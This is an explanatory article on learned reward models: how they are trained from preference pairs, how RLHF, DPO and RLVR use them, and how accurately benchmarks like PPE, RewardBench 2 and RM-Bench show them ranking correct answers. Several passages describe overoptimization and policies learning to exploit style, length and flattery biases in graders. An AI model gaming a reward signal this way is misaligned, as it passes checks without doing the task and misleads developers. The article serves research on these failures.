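# How accurate learned reward models are, and how their errors limit self-improving AI training

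## Reward models and self-training loops

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score for how good the answer is. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model being trained, called the policy, writes several answers to a prompt. The reward model scores them, and training then makes the policy more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. Repeating this many times creates a self-training loop, in which the policy learns from text it produced itself and human judgment enters mainly through the data used to train the reward model.

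Reward models are attractive because they make training cheaper. A company can pay people to compare tens of thousands of answers, then use a reward model to score millions more. But nobody reads most of those answers, and a wrong score affects the policy as much as a right one.

Researchers first trained reward models on human comparisons in 2017, for simulated control tasks, and applied them to language models from 2019. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that came before ChatGPT, set the pattern in 2022. Its developers used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy against it, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025, revised November 2026). In *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, Lambert, Gilbert and Zick (2023) chose the term "reward model" to name a target for optimization, and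 they warn against treating it as an accurate picture of human values.

### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry formula

Most reward models learn from preference pairs. A labeler sees one prompt with two answers and picks the better one; the dataset records that answer as "chosen" and the other as "rejected". Labelers often also rate how strongly they prefer it, on a five-point or eight-point scale, but developers usually keep only the choice. Some projects ask labelers to rank several answers and then split the ranking into pairs. InstructGPT's labelers ranked four to nine answers per prompt, which gives between 6 and 36 pairs.

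The chosen answer in this procedure doesn't have to be correct. Lambert notes that both answers may be wrong, and the chosen one may only be less wrong, clearer, or safer. The labeler may also be another language model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but more bias, so AI labelers tend to repeat the same kinds of mistakes.

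To turn choices into scores, developers use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every item has a hidden strength and that observed choices reflect those strengths with some noise. If *a* and *b* are the scores of answers A and B to the same prompt, the predicted probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

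If response A scores 2.0 and response B scores 1.2, the difference is 0.8, and the predicted probability that A is preferred is 1/(1 + e^−0.8), or about 69%. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%.

To build the scorer, developers take an existing language model and attach a small output layer, which converts the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They then adjust the whole network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For one pair, the quantity to minimize (the loss) is

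loss = −log P(chosen over rejected) = log(1 + e^(rejected score − chosen score))

In the example, the loss is 0.37 if the labeler chose A and 1.17 if the labeler chose B. Each training step raises the chosen answer's score and lowers the rejected one's, in proportion to the probability the model gave the rejected answer. That probability is 0.31 in the first case and 0.69 in the second. Pairs where the model already scores the chosen answer far above the rejected one barely change the model.

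Lambert points out that the formula uses only the difference between the scores. Scores of 12.0 and 11.2 give the same 69%. Because both answers in a training pair belong to one prompt, adding a different constant to the scores on each prompt would not change the loss. A score of 2.0 on a geometry problem and 1.5 on a poem therefore does not show that the geometry solution is better, and a positive score does not mean that an answer is right. The gap predicts how often labelers would pick A. It is the same whether every labeler leans mildly toward A or 69% of them are certain of A and the rest are certain of B.

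The formula also ranks all answers in a single order. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no three scores can reproduce their choices. Lambert lists such cycles among the ways measured preferences depart from the theory.

### Other sources of reward

A reward model can also learn directly from correctness labels. Lambert uses "outcome reward model" for a model that trains on single answers, rather than pairs, each labeled 1 for correct or 0 for incorrect, and that outputs an estimated probability of correctness. Researchers use the term loosely, though. *AgentV-RL* (2026) lists several preference-trained scorers as outcome reward models because they score whole solutions. Developers can also train a Bradley-Terry model on pairs in which the chosen answer is correct and the rejected one is incorrect. The source of a model's labels is therefore a better guide to what its scores mean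 than the model's name.

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Usually, annotators mark every step as correct, neutral or incorrect, and the model learns to predict the mark at the end of each step. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) explains that language models sometimes reach a correct final answer through faulty reasoning, which a check of the answer alone cannot detect. Because step labels are expensive, many projects estimate them by having a model finish the solution several times from a given step and recording how often it reaches the correct answer. The label then measures how likely the solution is to succeed from that step, which can be high even if an earlier step is wrong, because a random continuation can still reach the correct answer. According to Pan and colleagues, models that treat every step as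 a separate classification problem may also give high scores to late steps that rest on an early mistake.

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade. In an early version, the prompt shows a question and two answers, asks for a short comparison, and requires a verdict of A, B or tie. It also tells the judge to disregard the order and length of the answers, but these can still bias the verdict. To counter order bias, *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), which predicts which of two websites people will prefer, runs every comparison twice with the sides swapped and averages the results. With enough training data from the same domain, a Bradley-Terry model can be more accurate in that domain than an off-the-shelf judge and cheaper to run. However, a judge needs no training data and can switch tasks with a change of prompt. The judge in *Interaction-as-a-Judge*, for example, also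 labels each requirement for a website as working, broken or impossible to verify. Generative reward models fall between these two types. They are language models trained specifically to grade, and they write a critique before giving a score or verdict.

A verifier checks whether an answer is correct. The simplest kind follows a rule, such as comparing a final number with an answer key, running a program against tests, or checking that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. These checks have no learned component to mislead, but they can still fail. For *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) inspected every mathematics item by hand because automatic extraction of final answers was too brittle.

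By late 2026, developers choose the source of reward according to what they can check. Rule-based and test-based verifiers supply the reward in mathematics, code and other tasks with a definite result. Preference-trained scorers are used mostly for style, helpfulness and other qualities that people can recognize more easily than define. For work that falls between these, such as scientific reasoning, research reports and long-form writing, Lambert describes a growing use of LLM judges with rubrics, which are lists of criteria specific to a prompt. Process reward models appear more in research and in guiding a search through partial solutions; none of the standard recipes that Lambert describes, from InstructGPT to DeepSeek R1, includes them as a stage. One model can learn from several signals. DeepSeek R1's last training stage combined verifiable rewards for reasoning problems with preference-trained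 reward models for general requests. For several 2026 models, including Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4, developers merged about ten separately trained specialists into the final model.

### One round of the loop

Suppose a developer has 1,000 prompts and samples 16 answers to each from the policy, with enough randomness that the answers differ. The reward model scores all 16,000 answers. The developer then selects the best answers or weights each one according to its score, trains the policy on them, and repeats the process with the updated policy.

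In the second round, the policy writes different answers than it did in the first. If the reward model stays fixed, it scores text that looks less and less like its training data. Pan and colleagues describe this as a shift from interpolation to extrapolation.

The methods in use differ mainly in how they select answers and train on them. The simplest is filtering and fine-tuning, also known as rejection sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring answer to each prompt and trains the policy to imitate it. DeepSeek used a version of this to produce about 800,000 training examples for R1. The choice of filter affects which prompts the training data covers. In a toy example from Lambert, with five prompts and four answers to each, the best answer per prompt covers all five prompts, while the five highest scores overall include two answers to the third prompt and none to the fifth. The second filter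 also compares scores between prompts, which Bradley-Terry training does not put on a common scale. As a control, Lambert suggests training a second copy of the policy on randomly selected answers. If the reward-selected copy does no better, the reward model has contributed nothing. Best-of-N sampling also generates and scores several answers, but returns the top-scoring one to the user instead of training on it.

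Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses low-scoring answers as well. Instead of imitating a winner, the training algorithm makes each sampled answer more or less probable according to how its reward compares with what the policy would be expected to get. RLHF normally adds a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, so that the policy maximizes

average reward − β × KL divergence from the starting model

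KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures how differently two models write. Researchers estimate it by sampling many answers from the current policy, dividing each answer's probability under the policy by its probability under the starting model, and averaging the logarithms of these ratios. Two identical models have a divergence of zero. The penalty, which is scaled by the number β, is large when the policy often produces text that the starting model would almost never produce. Malik and colleagues used a β of 0.05 in their main experiments. With that value, a 500-token answer (a token is a word or part of a word) in which every token has become 5% more probable loses about 1.2 points of reward, more than the 0.8-point difference between answers A and B above.

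Without a penalty or similar limit on how far it moves from the starting model, a policy can learn to produce text that scores well but reads badly, a problem called overoptimization. The penalty does not correct any scores, and it does little to prevent an incorrect answer from becoming more common if the starting model already wrote that answer fairly often.

The best possible policy under this objective multiplies the starting model's probability for each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to add up to one. A score gap of 0.8 therefore multiplies the odds between two answers by 2.2 when β is 1, and by nearly nine million when β is 0.05. Small errors in the scores can thus have large effects when β is small, though real training runs usually stop far short of this optimum.

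Direct preference optimization (DPO), from 2023, runs that formula backward. If the best policy follows from the scores, then the scores follow from the policy: an answer's score equals β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the starting model, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula the constant cancels, because only differences count. What remains is a loss that developers can apply to the policy itself:

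loss = −log σ(β × [log-ratio of the chosen answer − log-ratio of the rejected answer])

Here the log-ratio is the logarithm just described, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the same curve that turned 0.8 into 69%. DPO thus needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. It still fits a reward model implicitly, inside the policy, and mistakes in the preference labels still affect the policy. The loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' log-ratios, so training can make both answers less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. Basic DPO uses a fixed set of pairs, but it becomes a self-training loop when the current policy writes new pairs each round and a reward model or judge labels them.

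In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a verifier replaces the preference-trained scorer and typically gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. The policy may return to the same questions hundreds or thousands of times. It learns nothing from a question when its sampled answers are all correct or all incorrect, because their rewards are the same. Many developers keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time. Many reasoning projects drop the KL penalty, which Lambert attributes to longer training runs and to rewards that are harder to overoptimize than a learned preference score.

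### What counts as an error

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which the reward model scores the correct answer higher. Random guessing would score 50%. The measure suits Bradley-Terry models because it needs no cutoff and compares answers only within a prompt. It is easy to confuse with agreement with human choices, which many benchmarks also report as accuracy. Malik and colleagues separate the two and base their own test on correctness.

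A false positive is an incorrect answer that a verifier accepts or a reward model scores as if it were correct. A false negative is a correct answer that the verifier rejects. The harm from a given error rate depends on how often the policy is right. Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 5% of incorrect ones. If 200 of 1,000 answers are correct, it accepts 180 correct answers and 40 incorrect ones, so 18% of the accepted answers are wrong. On harder problems, where only 20 of 1,000 answers are correct, the same verifier accepts 18 correct answers and 49 incorrect ones, so 73% of the accepted answers are wrong.

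All of these measures assume a decision about whether the score should track human preference, correctness or sound reasoning. These often coincide, but not always. A student asked to simplify 16/64 might cross out the two sixes and write 1/4, which is the correct answer reached by an invalid method. A check against the answer key would accept the solution, while a good process reward model would mark the step as wrong. A human labeler could go either way, and might even prefer a careful, well-organized solution that makes an error at the end and gets 1/5.

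*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) treats telling correct final answers from incorrect ones and finding faulty steps as separate abilities that need separate tests. Similarly, *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that a judge can give the correct verdict for unreliable reasons. *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) proposes training judges on their stated reasons as well as their verdicts.

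The choice of evaluation method matters most when an LLM judge supplies the training reward, because a higher grade from the same family of judges may show only that the policy has learned to produce what those judges score highly. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* recommends a final test with an unrelated judge, held-out human labels, or a task with a checkable result.

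## How often reward models rank correct answers above incorrect ones

Leading reward models have published accuracies from 47% to more than 95% on tests with two answers to choose from, where guessing would give 50%. Much of that range comes from how researchers chose the answers. The most informative tests use the kind of answers that a reward model scores during training, which are several attempts at one question by the same language model, some right and some wrong.

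### Right and wrong answers from one model

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, built such a test, called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). They took questions from five benchmarks that come with answer keys or automatic checks: MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), MATH (competition mathematics), GPQA (graduate-level science), MBPP-Plus (short Python programs) and IFEval (instructions that a program can check). Four language models, including Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, each answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, 32 times per question. They discarded most questions that a model answered correctly less than 10% or more than 90% of the time, partly to remove lucky guesses, and kept about 128 per model and benchmark. They then drew five pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer from each set of 32.

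The table gives pairwise accuracy, in percent, for some of the graders they tested in October 2024.

| Grader | Knowledge | Math | Science | Code | Instructions | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Athene-RM-70B (reward model) | 77 | 79 | 59 | 68 | 62 | 69 |
| Claude 3.5, Arena-Hard prompt (LLM judge) | 81 | 86 | 63 | 54 | 58 | 68 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B (reward model) | 62 | 68 | 55 | 74 | 62 | 64 |
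| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward (reward model) | 70 | 65 | 57 | 49 | 63 | 61 |
| Claude 3.5, AlpacaEval prompt (LLM judge) | 66 | 63 | 56 | 52 | 57 | 59 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B (reward model) | 54 | 63 | 53 | 59 | 54 | 56 |
| Verbosity baseline | 48 | 50 | 48 | 31 | 52 | 46 |

The best reward model, Athene-RM-70B, ranked the wrong answer first in about 20% of math pairs and 40% of science pairs. With roughly 2,500 pairs per benchmark, sampling error is one or two percentage points, so Athene and Claude 3.5 are effectively tied overall. Nemotron, by far the largest reward model in the table, did no better than chance on code. The verbosity baseline, which always picks the longer answer, chose the correct program only 31% of the time.

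PPE also contains 16,038 pairs of answers on which users of Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing models, had voted. Athene agreed with 67% of those votes, close to its 69% accuracy on correctness. People disagree with each other about which answer is better, which limits how well any scorer can predict their votes. An answer key leaves much less room for disagreement, so Athene was wrong on most of the 31% of correctness pairs where it didn't match the key.

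### One correct answer among four

PPE's questions come from public benchmarks, and a grader may have seen some of them in training. Malik and colleagues avoided most of this problem in RewardBench 2 by taking about 70% of their 1,865 prompts from unreleased conversations between people and chatbots. In all but one domain, each prompt has one correct answer and three incorrect ones, and the grader has to give the correct answer the highest score, which guessing would do 25% of the time.

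The benchmark has six domains. Math (183 prompts) ranges from middle-school geometry to college calculus. Factuality (475) tests whether a grader notices false statements, and precise instruction following (160) uses requests such as answering without the letter u. Safety (450) covers when to refuse, and focus (495) covers whether an answer addresses the question. Ties (102) has questions with several equally good answers.

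The labels are more trustworthy in some domains than in others. Programs checked whether answers followed the precise instructions, and people checked every math item. For factuality, GPT-4o labeled the answers, and an item was kept only if Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the same answer as the most accurate, which removed around 30% of the items. The factuality scores may be somewhat too high, because two language models can make the same mistake and the removed items were probably among the harder ones.

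These are some of the leading results, in percent:

| Grader | Math | Factuality | Precise instructions | Average of six |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B (reward model) | 77.6 | 84.6 | 66.3 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B (LLM judge) | 72.7 | 87.2 | 54.4 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (LLM judge) | 89.8 | 75.5 | 61.9 | 79.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 (LLM judge) | 74.9 | 82.7 | 41.9 | 76.5 |
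| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct-RM-RB2 (reward model) | 69.9 | 81.3 | 41.9 | 76.1 |

The top scores were 89.8% for math, 87.2% for factuality and 66.3% for precise instructions, each from a different grader. Skywork's average of 84.1% was raised considerably by its scores on focus (98.4%) and safety (96.7%), which are poor measures of whether it can tell a correct solution from an incorrect one. The math and instruction sets are also small enough that gaps of a few points may be due to chance.

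All of these graders date from 2025 or earlier. Language models have become much better at mathematics since then, so the math figures for LLM judges in particular are probably too low for current models.

A score on prompts with four answers gives only a range for pairwise accuracy. Skywork failed on 22.4% of the math prompts, meaning that at least one of the three wrong answers outscored the correct one. Its pairwise accuracy was therefore between 77.6%, if all three outscored it in every failure, and 92.5%, if only one did.

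The low scores on precise instructions matter less than they seem to because a program produced the labels. A developer who needs to know whether a text contains the letter u can run that program instead of a reward model. The scores on math and factuality are more worrying because many real questions in those areas have no program that can check the answer.

### How the choice of answers changes the score

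The same reward model can score very differently on different benchmarks. One that Malik and colleagues built on Llama 3.1 8B scored 88.9% on the original RewardBench from 2024, 72.6% on RewardBench 2, 70.1% on RM-Bench and 64.6% on PPE's correctness pairs. Models that score higher on one of these benchmarks mostly score higher on the others, with correlations between the four of 0.95 to 0.98 across 17 models. But those correlations are inflated because the 17 included some models that the researchers had deliberately trained on reversed preferences, and these did badly on every benchmark. Nine ordinary models from one family were spread over 19 points on RewardBench 2 but only four points on PPE.

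The original RewardBench paired a correct, human-written solution to each math problem with an incorrect one from GPT-4. Reward models exceeded 95% accuracy on these pairs. *AceMath* (2024), which evaluates math reward models, cites an explanation for this from Kim and colleagues: human solutions tend to be shorter and less detailed than machine-written ones. A reward model could therefore score well by telling the two kinds of text apart, without checking the math.

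Kim and colleagues built RewardMATH to remove this shortcut. It uses the same 500 problems, but GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution, and language models supply nine incorrect ones. Most reward models then ranked the correct solution first on about 30% of the problems or fewer. Part of that drop comes from having ten solutions to choose from instead of two, which lowers the success rate of guessing from 50% to 10%. By the same calculation as above, a reward model could rank 92% of the pairs correctly and still choose a wrong solution on 70% of the problems.

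Mixing answers from several models does not by itself make a test easy. For the factuality domain, Malik and colleagues compared taking all four answers from one model with drawing them at random from a pool, and found no clear difference in difficulty. The older math pairs were flawed because who wrote a solution indicated whether it was correct. Drawing answers at random from a shared pool removes most of that correlation.

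The incorrect answers in a test can contain natural errors, which a model makes on its own, or planted errors, which it is instructed to make. Malik and colleagues used both kinds to test factuality, and the natural errors were harder for reward models to detect. A policy in training makes natural errors, so tests with planted ones will tend to overstate how accurate a reward model will be during training. About half of RewardBench 2's factuality items include planted errors, because natural errors alone would have left too few prompts.

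*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) was designed to hold style constant. GPT-4o wrote both the correct and the incorrect answer to most of its 1,327 prompts. In math and code, GPT-4o made the errors on its own. In general chat, the researchers got it to insert factual mistakes, which people then verified. In one example, about the thought experiment in which Schrödinger's cat is both alive and dead, a reward model gave 4.48 to a sentence that correctly said the cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the false sentence.

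GPT-4o also rewrote each answer in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with formatting such as headings and lists. Correct and incorrect answers in the same style have similar average lengths. For example, concise math solutions average 319 tokens when correct and 321 when incorrect. Pairing each correct version with each incorrect version gives nine comparisons per prompt. The two answers have the same style in three of them, the correct answer has the more elaborate style in another three, and the incorrect answer does in the remaining three.

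Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, among the best of the nearly 40 reward models tested on RM-Bench, averaged 70.1% accuracy over all nine comparisons. In the three where the incorrect answer had the more elaborate style, its accuracy was 46.6%, slightly worse than guessing. It must therefore have averaged about 82% on the other six. A benchmark containing only one of these groups would make the same model look either fairly good or useless. RM-Bench is still in use, and *AdaJudge* (2026) lists it among its test sets.

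A reward model is more likely to rank a correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect answer than above the incorrect answer it scores highest, and a search for high scores turns up the second kind. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) paired correct answers with the highest-scoring incorrect answer to the same problem, using problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Each answer was labeled by comparing its final number with the answer key. The scores of correct and incorrect answers overlapped substantially, and a "non-trivial fraction" of correct answers scored below incorrect answers to the same problem, but the paper does not give a rate.

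They then removed every pair in which the existing reward model did not score the correct answer at least 2 points above the incorrect one. This suited their aim of studying how a new reward model learns from an existing one's choices. But the existing model ranks 100% of the remaining pairs correctly because of this filter, so the set can't measure its accuracy. The filtered scores also show why overlap between the scores of correct and incorrect answers is a poor substitute for an error rate. The scores still overlapped heavily even though every pair was in the right order, because a wrong answer to one problem can outscore a correct answer to another.

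### Wrong solutions that outscore the reference

A second GSM8K study does give counts. In *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025) had language models solve the 1,319 test problems and compared each solution's reward-model score with that of the dataset's reference solution. They chose Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward for their experiments because it made the fewest serious errors. It scored an incorrect solution from Llama 3.1 8B above the reference on 3.3% of the problems.

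That figure overstates the reward model's accuracy, because Llama solved most of the problems and a correct solution cannot count as an error of this kind. Only 216 solutions were wrong, and 43 of them (20%) scored higher than the reference. The third and fourth columns below come from the same kind of calculation on the published counts.

| Reward model | Wrong solution above reference, share of all problems | Wrong solutions that outscored the reference | Correct solutions that outscored the reference |
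| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 3.3% | 20% (43 of 216) | 63% |
| URM-Llama-3.1-8B | 3.4% | 20% (45 of 220) | 33% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, version 0.2 | 5.2% | 32% (68 of 214) | 49% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, original | 12.2% | 67% (161 of 239) | 97% |

The last column serves as a control because both solutions are correct, so correctness cannot explain which one scores higher. The original Skywork model scored Llama's version higher 97% of the time. Most of its errors on wrong solutions probably reflect the same bias toward machine-written text. The second version, which lacks this bias, made fewer than half as many such errors. The comparison is limited because a reward model in training compares two of the policy's own solutions, and a bias toward machine-written text would affect both.

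### Preference-trained scorers and LLM judges

Neither general language models nor trained reward models are consistently the more accurate graders. In PPE, Claude 3.5 with its better prompt beat Athene by 4 to 7 points on knowledge, math and science, but trailed it by 14 on code and 4 on instruction following. In RewardBench 2, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Skywork's second-generation model by 12 points on math, but trailed it by 9 on factuality and 18 on focus. Claude Opus 4 was slightly behind Skywork's much smaller model on math.

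When a language model is used as a judge, its accuracy can depend more on the prompt than on the choice of model, so an accuracy figure is incomplete without the prompt. Claude 3.5 scored 86% on PPE's math pairs with one published judging prompt and 63% with another. Most of the reward models in the study scored above 63%, including some with only 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Published scores for judges may also be higher than a developer would see in training. Malik and colleagues tested each judge in two ways and reported the better result. In one test, the judge saw all four answers and picked the best. In the other, it rated each answer separately from 1 to 10. A judge that sees all four answers can check where they disagree, while a reward model scores each one alone. Separate ratings are closer to what many training methods need, but judges often gave several answers the same rating.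 The benchmark awards half a point for a two-way tie at the top, but in training a tie doesn't move the policy toward the correct answer.

Liu and colleagues also tested the implicit reward models in policies trained with direct preference optimization. On RM-Bench, these policies did better than comparable models with a separate scoring layer.

### The base model and the training text

Language models that are better at mathematics also tend to grade it more accurately. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) compares eight Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models and finds a correlation of 0.83 between their scores on MATH and their accuracy as graders on RewardMATH. Eight models is a small sample, but Malik and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained reward models from different language models on the same two sets of preference pairs. With both sets combined, a reward model built on Qwen 2.5 7B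 Instruct scored 71.6% on RewardBench 2's math domain, while one built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 61.7%. Even Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, with about ten times as many parameters as the Qwen model, produced a reward model that scored only 69.9%.

Preference data had no such consistent effect on math. Of the two sets, Tulu contains 270,000 pairs labeled by GPT-4o, and Skywork contains 80,000 pairs selected from existing datasets. Training Qwen on Skywork instead of Tulu raised its math score from 64.5% to 71.6%. The same switch lowered the score of an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model from 62.3% to 60.7%, and training that model on both sets gave 57.9%. The smaller of these differences could easily be noise, since there were 183 math prompts. Factuality depended much more clearly on the data. The same Tulu model scored 74.3% when trained on the Tulu pairs and 62.9% when trained on the Skywork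 pairs.

Training a reward model doesn't require preference labels. In *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) used 11 million tokens of mathematical web pages instead. They cut the text into passages, split each passage in two, and treated the second half as the chosen answer to the first. Second halves from other passages served as rejected answers, so in a batch of 32 passages, each first half had one chosen answer and 31 rejected ones. They trained with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.

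Starting from Llama 3.2 3B with an untrained scoring layer, training the model to prefer a passage's true continuation over text from elsewhere raised accuracy on RewardBench 2's math domain by up to 16.1 points and the average over all domains by up to 7.7. The rejected text need not contain mathematical errors. The model learns which text fits, and some of that skill evidently transfers to spotting wrong solutions. The math gain fell to 4.6 points when the researchers split passages only at the ends of sentences. They attribute the drop to having fewer neighboring pieces of the same document in each batch, since these are harder to reject than text on an unrelated topic.

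The resulting reward models still score well below those trained on preferences. The best, built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, averaged 57.0% on RewardBench 2, while Malik and colleagues reached 73.3% by training the same starting model on their combined preference data. The 3-billion-parameter Llama version averaged 36.2%.

### What "reliable" means for each use

Pairwise accuracy is the right measure when a reward model labels preference pairs, provided the test pairs come from the same policy. At 79% accuracy on math, Athene would mislabel 21 of every 100 pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. A reward model will also label pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, which the measure does not cover.

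In best-of-N sampling, the reward model has to rank the correct answer above every wrong one in the sample. RewardMATH is closer to this than a test with two answers. Ideally, the test should have as many answers as the developer plans to sample.

High pairwise accuracy is not enough for a developer who wants to keep every answer above a fixed score, because Bradley-Terry scores are not comparable between prompts. Frick and colleagues report a measure of how well scores separate correct from incorrect answers across cutoffs, but they first rescale the scores within each question, so a good result would not justify using one cutoff for all questions.

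In reinforcement learning, the size of the gap between two scores matters as well as which answer scores higher. RewardBench 2's ties domain tests this with questions that have many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model has to score every real rainbow color above every wrong answer, and the gap between right and wrong answers has to be larger than the spread among the right ones. A reward model that scores "green" far above "red" will train the policy to say "green", even though both are correct. Skywork's second-generation model scored 81.2% on this domain, and the best LLM judge in the comparison scored 90.6%. A developer also has to repeat any accuracy test on new samples as the policy changes.

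When a reward model compares two finished models, averaging over enough prompts removes most of the random error but not any bias toward one model. Malik and colleagues found that reward models tend to rank text from their own base model, or from its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models do. A Llama-based reward model is therefore a poor choice for deciding whether a Llama policy is better than a Qwen one, even if its pairwise accuracy is high.

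## Why training on preferences leaves errors about correctness

A Bradley-Terry reward model learns to predict labelers' choices, so correctness affects its scores only if it affects those choices and the model can detect it. Errors arise in five ways. Labels can be wrong, style can be correlated with correctness in the training data, the model may lack the knowledge to check an answer, the gap between two scores is not the probability that an answer is correct, and the policy may write answers unlike any in the training data.

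### Labels that don't record correctness

*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which human raters often agreed less than 77% of the time on helpfulness, harmlessness and summary quality. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten models on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of preference pairs about helpful and harmless answers. All ten scored below 0.74 on ROC-AUC, which measures how well a model's scores separate chosen from rejected answers (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). They point out that a labeler weighs helpfulness, correctness, safety, politeness and clarity together but records a single choice.

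Random disagreement mostly shrinks the score gaps, and with enough pairs a model can still learn the right order. Errors in the same direction do more harm. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on 186,000 chatbot answers, using each user's next message as a sign of satisfaction. Some users complained when the chatbot correctly refused a request. A language model found and corrected about 572 of the resulting labels, or 0.3% of the data. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model preferred a proper refusal 28.5% of the time, compared with 90.4% with them.

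Labelers who can't check whether an answer is correct may also err in one direction, because they have to judge it by something else, such as how thorough it looks.

When a reward model disagrees with a human label, it can be hard to tell which is wrong. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studied a small reward model from the OpenAssistant project that still ranked 26% of the pairs in HH-RLHF against the human label after training on that dataset. GPT-4 Turbo, used as a second labeler, found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of the pairs. Among the rest, it agreed with the human label on 86% of the pairs that the reward model had ranked in line with that label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but on only 34% of those that the reward model had ranked against the label both times. Some of the 26% therefore probably have bad labels, although two language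 models can also share a bias.

### Features that occur together

Suppose a reward model's score depends on only two features. A correct answer adds 1.0, and written-out steps add 1.5.

| Answer | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Correct, with steps | 2.5 |
| Wrong, with steps | 1.5 |
| Correct, without steps | 1.0 |
| Wrong, without steps | 0 |

If both answers show steps, or neither does, the reward model scores the correct one 1.0 higher and so always ranks it first. But it scores a wrong answer with steps 0.5 higher than a correct answer without them, which gives a predicted probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.5), or 62%, that a labeler prefers the wrong answer. This model would score 100% on a benchmark where the two answers match in style, and 0% on one that pairs correct answers without steps with wrong answers that show them.

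These weights could accurately describe labelers who pick the answer with steps 82% of the time when two answers are equally correct, and the correct answer 73% of the time when the styles match. But the same weights can arise even if every label is right. Suppose the chosen answer in every training pair is correct and has steps, while the rejected one is wrong and has none. The gap is then the sum of the two weights, 2.5, and the loss is 0.08. Weights of 2.0 for correctness and 0.5 for steps would give the same loss, and so would 0 and 2.5. The data don't favor any of these splits, and steps are usually easier to detect than correctness. Only pairs in which the two features don't vary together, such as a correct answer without steps chosen over a wrong one with steps, can show how much each should count.

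Real reward models show a less extreme version of this pattern. Peng and colleagues report that, on RM-Bench, the second version of Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked the correct answer first in 88.9% of pairs where that answer had the more elaborate style, 71.9% where the styles matched, and 42.1% where the wrong answer had the more elaborate style.

For the OpenAssistant model, Revel and colleagues estimated weights like those in the example, which they call feature imprints. They used GPT-4 Turbo to label each text in HH-RLHF for 19 features. The data was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness, and the others included eloquence and positive sentiment. They then used a regression to estimate how much each feature added to the score, adjusting for the prompt. Training on HH-RLHF changed the weight of harmlessness from −0.85 to 2.09 and reduced that of eloquence from 1.40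 to 0.81, so eloquence still raised the score after training, though by less than harmlessness did.

The model also remained slightly sensitive to tone. When a rewrite made the rejected answer sound more positive, the odds that the model switched to ranking the pair incorrectly rose by 12%. The model has only 435 million parameters, so these effects may differ in size in current reward models.

### "Flattery, Fluff, and Fog"

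Longer answers may get higher scores because they are better or because the reward model favors length itself. To separate these explanations, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, compared answers rewritten to change one feature at a time. They studied length, structure (lists instead of prose), jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. GPT-4o wrote an answer, rewrote it to add the feature, and then rewrote the result to remove it. They compared the last two versions with each other so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten.

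Three people compared each pair, and the majority choice became the human label. The researchers recruited participants online for four of the features but judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those questions were about research on language processing and often required specialist knowledge. They then tested four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the Skywork preference data, and three LLM judges: Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

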